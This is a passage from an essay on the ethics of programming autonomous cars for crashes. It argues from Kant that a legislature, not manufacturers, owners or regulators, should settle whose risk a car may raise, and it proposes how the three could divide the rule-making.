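Thomas Hobbes defended obedience mainly as a way to escape violence. Kant's argument would apply even in a peaceful society of well-meaning people, so it fits engineers well. A programmer who sincerely believes in harm minimisation and makes every car swerve accordingly has decided what rights the cyclist has without any authority over her, which would be wrong even if harm minimisation were the right principle.

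A survey wouldn't provide the missing authority. Players of the Moral Machine didn't think they were making law, and nobody could appeal against the result or vote to replace it. An elected legislature debates in public, must respect constitutional rights and can repeal its mistakes. Kant's argument also has a limit. People could not all consent to a law that denied some of them equal standing, so an engineer would have no duty to follow a law that told cars to spare the members of a ruling caste.

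The argument only identifies who should answer the question, so it doesn't help much if that authority hasn't decided. German law, for example, forbids weighting people by age but doesn't specify whether two lives outweigh one. A legislator who has to vote on that question can't defer to the law, and needs the moral arguments that the law was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Companies, owners, regulators and legislatures

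Kant's argument counts most clearly against leaving the decision to companies or owners. Manufacturers know their software best, but they have a financial incentive to favor the passengers, who are their customers, over a cyclist outside the car. Owners have a similar conflict of interest, and Savulescu and colleagues expect them to program their cars to save themselves and their families. They don't trust the market either, and think governments could offer incentives for buying more ethical cars, or even compel people to use them.

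Regulators have some of the expertise that legislators lack. They can test a planner in thousands of simulated emergencies and revise a threshold when sensors improve. But an official who decides how much danger a car may impose on one person to protect two is making a moral choice as well as a technical one. Voters can't easily remove that official, and a regulator that works closely with manufacturers may come to share their view of the problem.

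A legislature has the best claim to settle the principle, though it may do it badly. Its members may prefer vague wording, and drivers could outvote cyclists there as easily as in an online poll. Constitutional rights and courts give outvoted groups some protection, and so would a duty to publish how a proposed rule changes the risk to each group of road users. A citizens' jury that included cyclists and pedestrians could examine those figures before the vote. Legislators unsure which moral theory is right could still weigh the theories against one another when deciding how to vote.

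The legislature, the regulator and manufacturers could each settle part of the rule from the previous section, which limits the added risk to people outside the car and then minimises total risk. The legislature would decide whether leaving the lane needs a special justification, whom the limit protects and whether the number of people at risk matters. It would also set the limit, or at least a narrow range for it, because a limit of 0.05 and one of 0.5 lead to different manoeuvres. The regulator would specify how to estimate the risks and test whether cars comply. Manufacturers would choose the sensors and software and have to show that training hadn't changed the rule.

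Until a legislature decides, manufacturers have to put some rule in their cars. They can at least publish it, with the expected risk to each group of road users, so that legislators and the people at risk can object before anyone is hurt.
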